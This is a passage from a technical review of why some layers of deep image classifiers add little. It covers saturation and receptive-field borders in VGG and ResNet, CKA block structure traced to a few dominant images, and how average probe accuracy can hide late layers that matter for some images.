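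Researchers have also applied the test to fine-tuning, where a network continues training on a new task. Resetting a layer then restores its pretrained weights, which measures how much the network relies on what fine-tuning changed. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an ImageNet network on chest X-rays and found a pattern similar to that of ordinary training, except that the final classifier became critical. This is probably because the features were already formed, so the new classifier had to adapt to them. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to five language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. It replaces each layer together with its neighbours, which partly avoids the problem of layers compensating for one another, and reports that the critical layers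 did not depend on the dataset.

Resetting a layer and then retraining it gives stronger evidence that layers overlap. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images of which 10% had deliberately wrong labels, which the networks could only memorise. Resetting the last layers had little effect on the memorised answers. In a nine-layer ResNet, they reset one layer at a time, froze the rest and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the memorised wrong labels, even though the retrained layer had not been trained on those images since its reset, so the other layers already held what the network needed to produce them.

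## Layers that already see the whole image

Resetting and deleting layers shows which ones a trained network can spare, but not why the spare layers of plain networks are concentrated near the output. Mats Richter of Osnabrück University and co-authors attributed this to image size in a series of papers starting in 2020. They argue that the late layers are idle because no new part of the image is left for them to combine.

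### Saturation and the tail

Fitting a probe to every layer can take longer than training the network. Richter and colleagues therefore used saturation, which they could compute during training, to look for idle layers. They treated the features at each grid position of each image as one observation, with one number per channel, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these observations vary most. Saturation is the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the variance, divided by the number of channels, so a layer with 512 channels that needs 41 directions has a saturation of 8%.

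A tail is a run of at least three consecutive layers whose average saturation is at least 50% below that of the rest of the network. In VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 at 32 × 32 pixels, the tail began at the eighth of 13 convolutional layers. Probe accuracy stopped rising at the same layer, roughly matching the whole network's accuracy. The saturation curve varied little across 100 training runs.

The 99% threshold excludes some of what a network uses. When Richter and colleagues projected the output of every layer of VGG19 onto the directions that explain 99% of the variance, accuracy fell by an average of 36 percentage points over 40 trained networks. Keeping 99.95% of the variance caused no detectable loss, even though the projections kept less than a third of the directions. Errors accumulate across layers, so each layer may lose little, but the discarded 1% clearly matters. Saturation also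 fluctuates where the number of channels changes or the filters are 1 × 1. A low value suggests that a layer is idle, but most of the evidence comes from the probes.

### Where a network runs out of image

Let rₗ be the width in pixels of the receptive field of layer l, kₗ the width of its filters, and sₗ its stride, which is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Starting from r₀ = 1,

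rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) × s₁ s₂ ⋯ sₗ₋₁.

A filter of width k spans k − 1 gaps between neighbouring positions, and each gap is as many pixels wide as the product of the earlier strides. The same is true of pooling layers. In VGG networks, each 2 × 2 pooling layer with stride 2 adds one gap and doubles the width of the gaps in all later layers.

In *Size Matters*, Richter and colleagues print the formula with kₗ − 2 instead of kₗ − 1. This must be a misprint, since that version would give a first layer with 3 × 3 filters a receptive field of 2. The formula is correct in *Should You Go Deeper?*, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* derives the receptive field independently for both single-path and multi-path networks. The table shows the calculation for the first layers of VGG16.

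| Layer | Gap between input positions (pixels) | Receptive field of output (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Pooling | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 4 | 24 |
| Convolution 6 | 4 | 32 |
| Convolution 7 | 4 | 40 |
| Pooling | 4 | 44 |
| Convolution 8 | 8 | 60 |

For a 32-pixel image, the border layer is convolution 8, whose input has a receptive field of 44. Convolution 7 does not qualify because its input has a receptive field of exactly 32, which is no larger than the image. The observed tail of VGG16 therefore starts at the border layer.

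The same calculation for the other VGG networks gives the following borders for 32-pixel images.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Border layer | Layers from the border on | Final receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 134 |
| VGG13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 140 |
| VGG16 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 196 |
| VGG19 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 252 |

Richter and colleagues trained all four on CIFAR-10. In each network, saturation was high and probe accuracy rose in the layers before the border. Beyond it, saturation was low and probe accuracy was flat. They saw the same on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with images shrunk to 32 pixels. Masarczyk and colleagues, who favour the compression explanation, saw the probe accuracy of VGG-19 level off at the same border, so that observation alone isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

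Richter and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each position of a 4 × 4 grid in VGG16. At the fifth convolution, probes at the central positions were the most accurate and those at the corners the least. At the eighth, the four inner positions had reached the accuracy of the whole network, and by the last convolution every position had.

The rule uses only the width of the receptive field, but its position matters too. A receptive field of 44 pixels covers a 32-pixel image only if it is roughly centred. In the input to convolution 8, only the four inner positions see every pixel, and a corner position sees 26 of the 32 columns. Convolution 8 therefore adds new pixels at 12 of its 16 positions, and convolution 9 is the first layer that can't add any. The rule probably works anyway because the central positions are enough to classify the image. A corner position also sees the far side of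 the image only through the rim of its receptive field, where each pixel has few routes to the output. This may be why the corners still lagged at convolution 8.

Richter and colleagues think this also explains the fall in saturation. Saturation treats each grid position as a separate observation. When positions cover different parts of the image, their features vary in many directions. Once every position encodes the whole image, the features become alike and fewer directions account for the variance. A layer can therefore have low saturation merely because its positions have similar features.

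### Enlarging the image without adding detail

Richter and colleagues isolated the effect of image size by training the ImageNet version of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at three sizes. Accuracy rose from 84.64% at 32 pixels to 92.79% at 224, even though enlarging a 32-pixel image adds no information. At 224 pixels, probe accuracy improved over nearly the whole network, compared with only the first two thirds at 32 pixels.

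At 1024 pixels, accuracy fell back to 86.77%, and the idle stretch moved to the input side, where the first half of the network barely improved the probes. Each original pixel is now 32 pixels wide, and after nine of the 17 convolutions on the main path the receptive field is only 99 pixels, or about three original pixels. The early layers therefore probably had little useful information to combine. VGG16 followed the same pattern and did best at 160 pixels, the middle size. A weak gradient does not explain the idle early layers, since the same layers were productive on smaller images.

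Richter and colleagues then tested whether the size of the image or the size of the object in it matters. They placed each 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image at a random position on a black canvas of 160 × 160 pixels. Saturation and probe accuracy behaved much as they had at 32 pixels, including the tail. When they instead stretched the image to fill the 160 pixels, the processing was distributed very differently across the layers. They repeated the canvas test with ResNet18 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and with VGG16 on MNIST and got the same result. If we put 160 pixels into the border rule for VGG16, the border moves to the last convolution, so the tail should have vanished on the canvas images. The relevant size is evidently the object's, and the image size works in the rule only when the object fills the image.

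The canvas result also rules out padding as the cause of the tail. At 32 pixels, the last stage of ResNet18 works on a grid of a single position, so eight of the nine weights in each 3 × 3 filter are applied only to padding, which could leave the stage idle whatever its receptive field. On the canvas, the last grid has 5 × 5 positions, and the tail still appeared.

These experiments count against the simplest redundancy explanation, which predicts that the late layers would be idle at every size. We could still call those layers redundant, but how many are surplus depends on how many layers it takes to cover the object, not on how difficult the task is.

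Enlarging images also improved accuracy on larger datasets. Richter and colleagues shrank images from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, to 32 pixels and then enlarged them back to 224, which restores the size but not the detail. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same network's accuracy on ordinary 224-pixel images. EfficientNet-B0 is a compact network from 2019 whose designers scaled depth, width and image size together.

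| Network | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, enlarged to 224 | iNaturalist, 32 pixels | iNaturalist, enlarged to 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 15.4 | 66.1 | 36.8 | 58.4 |
| ResNet18 | 45.7 | 67.4 | 30.4 | 52.7 |
| ResNet50 | 28.2 | 71.8 | 33.9 | 54.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 19.3 | 64.5 | 15.3 | 63.8 |

Size alone recovered a good part of the loss in every case, and lost detail accounts for the rest. These figures are for whole networks, so they do not show which layers produced the recovery.

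### Moving the border in a fixed image

The reverse test keeps the image at 32 pixels and changes how fast the receptive field grows. A dilated convolution spreads the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter over a 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 area. In VGG19, the 5 × 5 version moves the border from convolution 8 to convolution 6, and the 7 × 7 version moves it to convolution 5. Richter and colleagues tried the first in *Size Matters* and the second in *Should You Go Deeper?*, and both times the flat stretch began at the new border. Removing the skip connections from ResNet18 makes it a plain network whose border is convolution 5, because its first two layers each halve the grid, which makes the receptive field grow faster in later layers. The rule held there too, although this network differs from VGG in both downsampling and layout.

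Dilation changes neither the depth nor the number of weights, so a larger network can't be why the tail starts earlier. A dilated filter skips pixels, and any resulting loss in feature quality might make the tail start earlier, but it would not explain why the tail starts where the formula predicts.

In *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training*, Richter, Malihi and colleagues (2021) trained the four VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with an eighth of the usual filters in each layer, which leaves roughly 1/64 of the weights. Accuracy fell, but the probes still improved only minutely past the border, which did not move. If the tail layers were merely spare capacity, a network this short of filters should have used them. Width and task difficulty changed the general level of saturation without creating or removing a tail.

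Together with the results on enlarged images, this is the best evidence in the series that the late layers of plain networks on small images add little because of the images' size. It doesn't show why a layer needs new pixels to be useful. A layer that receives no new pixels still multiplies its input by weights and applies a rectifier, so it could compute something that a linear rule on the earlier features can't. The finding that such layers add so little is empirical, and it holds less exactly on harder tasks.

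### Why skip connections postpone the border

In a network with several routes from input to output, one layer can combine features with different receptive fields. Richter and colleagues at first ignored the skip connections and used the largest receptive field. The rule then failed in *Size Matters*, where probe accuracy in ResNet18 and ResNet34 kept rising long after the border. They concluded that skip connections let a network use layers past the border, because features with small receptive fields can bypass some layers and be processed later. In an appendix to *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, they likewise wrote that the rule works for plain networks but not for those with skip or dense connections.

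*Should You Go Deeper?* revised this. Richter and colleagues built two test networks in which each block adds together the outputs of two parallel routes. In the smaller network, one route had a 3 × 3 filter and the other a 7 × 7 filter. The larger network had twice as many blocks and a different number of layers on each route. Probe accuracy did not visibly change at the border calculated from the largest receptive field. On both routes, it stopped improving at the border calculated from the smallest one. This suggests that a network does not combine information from across the image as early as its largest receptive field would allow.

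A skip connection is the extreme case because it doesn't widen the receptive field at all. In ResNet18 the first two layers give a receptive field of 11 pixels, and a signal that takes every skip connection still has that receptive field when it reaches the last block. The smallest receptive field grows inside each block and drops back to 11 pixels at the start of the next. Its peak in each block rises with depth because neighboring positions in the feature map get farther apart in the image. For 32-pixel images, the smallest receptive field of a layer's input first exceeds the image at the second convolution of block 6, which is the thirteenth of the 17 convolutions on the main path, whereas the largest first exceeds it at the fifth. The thirteenth is also the first layer where probe performance dropped sharply, as it does in bypassed layers.

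With this change, the rule fitted both ResNets. It also fits the earlier paper's finding that ResNet18 had no tail on TinyImageNet at its native 64 pixels, since the formula puts the border for that size at the last convolution.

The reasoning behind the rule is less convincing here than in plain networks. The smallest receptive field falls back to 11 pixels at every block, so the first convolution of block 8 receives features that cover very little of the image and could presumably still combine them. The rule works only if we take the first crossing and ignore the later drops. Richter and colleagues do not explain why the first crossing should count for more.

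Richter and colleagues also expected attention modules to change which layers were productive. A squeeze-and-excitation module averages each channel over the whole grid and uses the averages to compute one multiplier per channel. A spatial attention module computes one multiplier per grid position, and CBAM does both. All three let information from the whole image affect every position, so they might extend the productive part of the network or end it early. The team added each kind to ResNet18, with and without skip connections, and trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy varied a little, but the productive and unproductive layers stayed the same.

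One plausible reason is that a multiplier can strengthen or weaken features but can't give a position information about where things are in the rest of the image. A layer still has to assemble the shape of an object through its filters. This narrows the original hypothesis, because only spatial patterns that pass through the convolutions seem to count, not global information in general.

### Removing the tail

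Richter and colleagues replaced the tails of VGG11, VGG13, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet34 and the two networks with parallel routes with global average pooling and a softmax classifier. They trained every version ten times on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results. All eight shortened networks were more accurate than the originals, with fewer weights and less computation. The earlier test on VGG19 raised accuracy by nearly three points and reduced computation from 399 million to 229 million operations per image.

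The size explanation predicts that the shortened networks would match the originals, but they did slightly better, so something about the extra layers did mild harm. One possible cause is that plain layers have difficulty copying their input, which made He and colleagues' deep plain networks worse than shallower ones. This explanation fits the VGG networks better than the residual networks, which can copy their input easily.

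The other fix keeps all the layers and slows the growth of the receptive field. The ImageNet versions of ResNet18 and ResNet34 begin with a strided 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling layer, which together shrink the feature map fourfold in each direction. Replacing them with a single 3 × 3 convolution of stride 1 cuts the final receptive field of ResNet18 from 435 pixels to 109. (The formula and *Feature Space Saturation during Training* both give 435 for the original, while *Size Matters* gives 413.) The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 32 pixels.

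| Network | With early downsampling (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.61 | 91.95 |
| ResNet34 | 82.76 | 92.21 |

ResNet34, which has 16 more layers than ResNet18, was almost two points worse with early downsampling but slightly better without it, on the same images and with the same training. Removing the downsampling also eliminated the tail in both networks. With a different training recipe, Richter and colleagues got the modified ResNet18 above 94%.

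This change makes every grid in the network 16 times as large and raises the computation for one image with ResNet18 from 0.04 billion operations to 0.56 billion. Enlarging the images to 224 pixels gives about the same accuracy but takes 1.83 billion operations. Richter and colleagues do not recommend a single best fix because cutting off the tail is the only one of the three that reduces computation.

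### Training length and optimiser

Under-training is the main remaining alternative explanation. If it caused the tail, training longer or differently should shorten it. Richter and colleagues report that changing the learning rate, optimiser, batch size, image augmentation or number of epochs did not alter their conclusions, as long as the network learned something. The papers also use different training recipes, including 30 epochs with the Adam optimiser and 60 epochs of stochastic gradient descent, and tails appear with all of them.

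Richter and colleagues also followed saturation during training. In VGG11 and VGG19, at both full and one-eighth width, saturation settled at about the same pace as the loss. The tail was already visible early in training. The late layers did not start idle and then catch up, as we would expect if they were lagging behind.

To see whether overfitting affects saturation, they trained a small fully connected network for 8 epochs, enough to converge, and for 20 epochs, enough for the validation loss to rise again. Saturation levelled off and stayed level as the network overfit. This is only weak evidence about tails, because the network was not convolutional and they tracked a single hidden layer.

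These results don't rule out the second kind of under-training, in which the updates to the late layers are too small however long training goes on, because no experiment raised the learning rate for those layers alone. But the results on enlarged images make that explanation less plausible. With the same optimiser and number of epochs, the same layers became productive when the objects were bigger. Weak updates would therefore have to depend on object size, and the simplest explanation for that is that the layers could not improve the result on small images.

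### Harder tasks, larger images and newer networks

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, whose small images are filled by objects from ten classes. On MNIST, which is easier, Richter and colleagues found that probe accuracy nearly levelled off before the border and rose only slightly up to it, so the network had almost solved the task before its layers could see the whole image. The border is therefore better read as the latest point at which a plain network stops improving much, since the idle stretch can start earlier.

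On harder tasks, layers past the border can still help. *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (Tzach, Meir and colleagues, 2025), an independent study from Bar-Ilan University, used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 32-pixel images. The team removed the last three convolutions from VGG-16, leaving ten, and kept one fully connected layer as the classifier. They call this network VGG-11, but it is not the standard VGG11. It reached an accuracy of 0.76, about the same as the full VGG-16's 0.75. They then trained a classifier on the output of each layer from the fifth convolution on.

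| Convolution | Accuracy of classifier |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.76 |

Under the border rule, convolution 8 should add almost nothing, but it added four points, and convolution 9 added one more. Tzach and colleagues also attribute the idle layers to the receptive field, but they count differently. Convolution 8 works on a 4 × 4 grid, and three 3 × 3 convolutions in a row cover 7 × 7 positions, enough for the output at one corner to depend on the opposite corner. So they expect layers to be useful up to convolution 10. The measured gains stop between these two predictions, at about the layer where every position's receptive field covers the whole image. On a harder task than CIFAR-10, the outer positions may matter more.

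Even the useful late layers contained many unnecessary connections. Tzach and colleagues removed about 90% of the connections between filters in convolutions 9 and 10, and smaller shares in convolutions 6 to 8, keeping only those that link filters responding to at least one common class. Accuracy was 0.758 immediately after the removal and 0.76 after a few more epochs of training. Removing similar shares at random reduced accuracy to chance, and further training brought it back only to 0.61. So this network has redundancy within layers as well as the size effect between them.

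The dependence on object size is a more basic limit. The border is easy to calculate for CIFAR-10 because one object fills each image, but in ordinary photographs objects vary in size and position, so no single border applies. Richter and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to object detection, where a network has to find several objects of different sizes in one picture.

There is little evidence at ImageNet scale. Richter and colleagues trained ResNet18 and VGG16 on ImageNet and iNaturalist at 32 and 224 pixels, but measured only saturation because probes required too much compute. Tails appeared at 32 pixels, where ResNet18 reached 25.88% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 65.63% at 224 pixels. This shows that a mismatch can occur on large datasets if we shrink the images drastically, which few people do.

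At the usual input size of 224 pixels, the formula gives no border in any of the four VGG networks, because even in VGG19 the input to the last convolution has a receptive field of 220 pixels. But Fischer and Pitts found that VGG accuracy levelled off between 11 and 19 layers on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to that size, so something other than a mismatch between receptive field and image size must limit these networks.

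Residual networks are even further from the border at 224 pixels. With the standard first layers, the smallest receptive field never exceeds 75 pixels at the input to any layer of a ResNet, whatever its depth. The size explanation therefore can't account for the many blocks of ResNet152 that Zhang and colleagues could reset on ImageNet. It also doesn't apply to Veit and colleagues' 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has no early downsampling. The smallest receptive field in that network is at most 11 pixels at every layer's input, far below the image's 32 pixels, yet most blocks were dispensable when removed one at a time.

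Most newer convolutional networks have skip connections around every block, so by the same arithmetic their borders should come late or not at all at normal image sizes. The one direct measurement in a more recent design fits this. Tzach and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-100 and fitted classifiers near the end of the network. Accuracy was still rising slightly there, from 0.85 after the second block of the eighth stage to 0.86 after the third and 0.87 at the output.

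## Long runs of layers with nearly the same representation

Saturation describes one layer at a time, but researchers can also compare two layers directly. When a long run of layers has nearly the same features, those layers appear to do nothing. A group at Google found such runs in plain networks in 2019 and in large residual networks in 2020. In 2022 the group traced the runs in residual networks to a small number of images, which makes them weaker evidence of idle layers than they first seemed.

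### Comparing two layers

Comparing two layers feature by feature doesn't work, because they may have different numbers of features and the same information may sit in different channels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared the arrangement of the images instead. For one layer and n images, they subtract each feature's mean and compute the dot product of the features for every pair of images. This gives an n × n table, K. A second layer gives another table, L. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure they adopted, treats each table as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine between the two lists:

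CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of images i and j. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if the two have nothing in common.

Suppose four images have features (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the next layer drops the second feature. Let K and L be the matrices of dot products between the images' features before and after that layer. The first row of K is 5, 3, −3, −5 and the first row of L is 4, 4, −4, −4. The other rows pair the same values in a different order, so CKA = 64 / √(68 × 64) ≈ 0.97. The score is high even though the layer dropped one of the two features. If the classes depended on that feature, the network could no longer tell them apart.

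Rotating the four points, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA at 1. Stretching only the second feature fourfold lowers it to 0.47, although probe accuracy stays the same. Layers can therefore differ in CKA but not in probe accuracy, or the reverse. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that responds to such stretching, because one that ignored every invertible linear change could not distinguish between two layers that each have at least as many independent features as there are images. Convolutional layers often have that many.

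"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested linear CKA on ten copies of a small convolutional network trained from different starting weights, by looking for each layer's closest match in the other copies. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, which unlike linear CKA ignores invertible linear changes, was right at most 10.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

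CKA overstates similarity when there are few images relative to features. If two layers each have p random features per image and nothing in common, their score over n images is about p/(n + p), which is 0.5 with as many features as images and 0.91 with ten times as many features. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this bias and a version of CKA that corrects it. The paper also cites work showing that the score is sensitive to shifting a subset of the points, and that it can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing the network's behaviour.

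### A plain network at four depths

Kornblith and colleagues took a ten-layer plain network for CIFAR-10 and repeated its layers two, four and eight times. The networks used batch normalization, with 96 channels in the early layers and 192 in the later ones. The border layers in the table come from the receptive-field formula for 32-pixel images.

| Layers | Convolutions | Average accuracy (%) | Border layer | Convolutions from the border on |
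|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93.9 | none | 0 |
| 18 | 16 | 94.8 | 12 | 5 |
| 34 | 32 | 93.7 | 15 | 18 |
| 66 | 64 | 91.3 | 17 | 48 |

In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers had features very similar to those of the last layer. Consistent with this, probe accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. In the shallower networks, it rose progressively through the layers.

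The size explanation fits the deepest network well. Its border is convolution 17, and every position's receptive field covers the whole image by about convolution 28, so both points fall before the middle of the network. The explanation fits the 34-layer network less well, because more than half of that network's convolutions also lie past the border, yet Kornblith and colleagues reported no early plateau in it. Size also doesn't explain why accuracy fell by 3.5 points between 18 and 66 layers, which looks like the degradation that He and colleagues found. The fall was much milder than in their 110-layer plain network, perhaps because these networks were shallower and several times wider.

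A 62-layer residual network had no long run of similar layers. Its features after each addition resembled those after other additions, especially within the same stage, but did not resemble the features inside the blocks.

### Block structure in large residual networks

Runs of similar layers do appear in residual networks that are large enough. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained residual networks of 14 to 164 layers on CIFAR-10, some with up to ten times the usual number of channels. They compared every layer with every other, using an unbiased estimate of the sums in CKA, and drew the scores as a map. In the deep networks and the wide ones, a large square of very high similarity appeared on the map, mostly in the last two stages. They called this the block structure. (The "block" is the square on the map, which can span many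 residual blocks.)

Whether a block of similar layers appeared depended on the network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on fewer images, the block appeared in narrower and shallower networks. On the harder CIFAR-100, it appeared only at greater depth, so they added networks of 218 and 224 layers. It appeared in every training run, although its size and position varied, and also in wide networks without skip connections. The redundancy explanation would predict all of these results.

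Two further tests supported that reading. First, the accuracy of linear probes rose steadily through networks without the block structure, but in networks with it, accuracy improved little inside the structure. Probes placed before and after the residual additions also differed in accuracy, which suggested that the skip connections were largely responsible for preserving the features there. Second, Nguyen and colleagues deleted residual blocks one by one, working backwards from the end of each stage. Deletions in the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with the block structure, but a larger effect in networks without it. The loss of accuracy varied between training runs and seemed to depend on how large and clear the structure was.

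They published both tests as curves, but the accuracies of the whole networks show how little the extra layers contributed. Going from 110 to 164 layers raised accuracy from 94.3% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 74.0% to 73.9% on CIFAR-100. Among networks ten times as wide as usual, a 38-layer network reached 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and a 14-layer one reached 96.0%.

### One dominant direction

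Layers inside the block structure still apply nonlinear transformations to their input. Nguyen and colleagues found that the rectifiers in these layers set about as many features to zero as rectifiers elsewhere in the network. The similarity between the layers' representations must therefore come from something these transformations preserve.

To find it, they rewrote CKA in terms of each layer's principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of the first layer and uᵢ the list of the images' positions along it, scaled to length 1. With μⱼ and vⱼ for the second layer,

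CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²).

CKA weights each pair of components, one from each layer, by the product of their variances, so a large component counts for far more than its share of the variance. Suppose one shared component carries half of the variance at both layers, and fifty others at each layer carry one percent each. Even if the fifty at one layer are unrelated to the fifty at the other, CKA is 50² / (50² + 50 × 1²) = 2,500 / 2,550 ≈ 0.98.

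In the large networks, the first principal component of the layers inside the block structure explained a large fraction of the variance and placed the images in nearly the same positions from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that component from every layer, the block structure nearly vanished from the map of similarity between layers. Removing it hardly changed the map in smaller networks, where it explained much less of the variance.

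Networks trained from different starting weights learned similar features in the layers outside the block structure, but not in the layers inside it. The dominant direction in one network had no counterpart in another, so it might have come from chance in training rather than from the images.

### A few images with the same background

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces the dominant direction to a few images whose values along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one 164-layer network, these images all had blue backgrounds. In a network with the same architecture but different starting weights, they had white ones. The same images dominated throughout the run of similar layers. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue scans, the dominant images shared other simple traits,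 such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

A test with solid-colour images supported the role of colour. Nguyen and colleagues filled an entire image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the network whose dominant images were blue, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the originals, while solid white ones produced much smaller ones. The other network showed the opposite pattern.

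They then left the dominant images out of the comparison. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block structure in all three 164-layer networks they examined, and in one of them removing the top 1% was enough. Versions of CKA that replace the dot product with another measure of similarity gave weaker blocks, and removing the dominant images eliminated any blocks that appeared.

One percent of the images can determine a CKA score. If an image's features are ten times as long as usual, its dot product with another such image is about 100 times as large. CKA multiplies the dot products from two layers, so that pair counts about 10,000 times as much as an ordinary pair. When 1% of the images are like this, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two such images, but together these pairs count about as much as all the others.

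The dominant images depended on more than the starting weights. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 epochs, the similarity map showed some structure after the first epoch and changed little after epoch 20, but the dominant images kept changing until much later. The first principal component began to explain most of the variance around training step 30. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the late layers of VGG-19 lost most of their independent directions about as early in training, although a connection between the two effects is a guess.

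### Similarity as evidence of idle layers

High CKA alone is therefore weak evidence of redundancy. Just 1% of the images can produce a solid square on a similarity map, but they can change a probe's accuracy by at most one percentage point, because accuracy counts every test image once. Deleting layers is also a safer test than CKA, because it measures the effect on answers to all the images.

Leaving out the dominant images also shows that these layers change the features of ordinary images. The flat probe curves imply that these changes did little to separate the classes, and the deletions imply that the trained network could do without many of them. So the evidence for redundancy in these networks comes from the probes and deletions, which are consistent with the map but do not depend on it.

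De and Smith showed that each block in a very deep residual network starts out adding only a small share of the signal, so features will be similar from one block to the next even when every block is useful.

Other similarity measures can give a different picture. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) tracked how each image's nearest neighbours change through a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Half of the neighbours were replaced over about 20 layers in the second stage and 30 in the third, but over only one layer in the last. Linear CKA with the output layer, by contrast, rose steadily from the early layers on. Zhang and colleagues trained a network without most of the blocks in the slow-changing stretch and found that the stretch was needed for this task.

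*No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly concludes only that high CKA between late layers shows they preserve the arrangement of the images, not that they copy their input. It attributes the similarity to simplicity bias, networks' tendency to rely on the simplest features that predict the answer. Once early features separate the data, later layers need to rearrange it less. This is close to the redundancy explanation, but it would not explain why the block structure disappears when a few blue images are removed.

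These limits matter for pruning, including in transformers, because similarity is often used to choose which layers to remove. *RedTest* (2024) proposes dropping a layer when its CKA with the next one exceeds a threshold, so a few images with very large features could cause a useful layer to be removed. *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective* (2024) instead removes a candidate block, then compares the final features of the full and shortened networks. This is closer to a deletion test because it measures how removing the block changes the network's final features, although such images could still dominate the score.

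### Training without the dominant direction

If the block structure marked layers that training had wasted, preventing it might make those layers useful. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the loss,

α × max(s − 0.2, 0),

where s is the share of a layer's variance that its first component explains and α sets the strength. The penalty is zero until that share passes 20%. They applied it to the rectifier outputs from the second stage onward and chose α from 0.1, 1 and 10. The block structure disappeared, and accuracy did not fall in any of the 14 settings they tested. The table gives nine of them, with accuracy in percent.

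| Training images | Layers | Width | Standard training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6% of images | 56 | 1 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 6% of images | 26 | 10 | 80.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 6% of images | 38 | 10 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | 1 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 | 1 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 | 10 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 218 | 1 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 | 1 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
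| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 10 | 80.5 | 81.1 |

The gains were 0.6 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and the reduced CIFAR-10 set, but only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the full CIFAR-10 set, which could come from tuning α. With the penalty, the 164-layer network was still only 0.1 points better than the 110-layer one. The dominant direction therefore doesn't explain why the extra layers failed to help on CIFAR-10, and redundancy remains the simpler explanation.

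Several ordinary training methods also weakened the block structure. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced it, as the background finding would suggest. Starting from a pretrained network or training on batches of 16 images instead of 128 also reduced it. Shake-Shake regularization, which mixes parallel branches of each residual block in random proportions, eliminated it at every network size tested. Methods that weakened the first component generally gave slightly better accuracy than standard training, but Nguyen and colleagues warned against attributing the improvement to the missing block structure, because each method may also affect accuracy in other ways.

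## Late layers that matter only for some images

Each image counts equally in average probe accuracy, so a few extreme images can't distort it as they can CKA. But a layer that decides the answer for only a few images also barely changes the average, so it can look unused.

### How a flat average can hide useful layers

Suppose a 16-layer network classifies 1,000 test images. For 900 easy images, probes give the right answer from layer 8 onward. For the other 100, the network does not settle on an answer until layer 16. A probe at layer 8 gets 40 of these right, and the whole network gets 70 right.

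Average accuracy therefore rises from 94% to 97% over the last eight layers, less than 0.4 points per layer, so the curve looks almost flat. At a threshold of 95% of final accuracy, the network's effective depth is at most half its total depth. Yet the last eight layers halve the error rate and raise accuracy on the hard images from 40% to 70%.

The average can hide even more if late layers also spoil some answers. Between any two layers,

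change in accuracy = share of images corrected − share of images spoiled.

Suppose the last eight layers correct the predictions for 45 hard images and make 15 correct predictions wrong. The curve is the same as before because the net gain is still 30 images, but the layers have changed the result for 60. If they correct 30 and make 30 wrong, the curve is flat.

By the same equation, late layers can change many answers while the accuracy curve stays flat only if they make about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Such layers affect the results for individual images but don't improve overall accuracy, so removing them may still be reasonable.

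### Classifiers attached to intermediate layers

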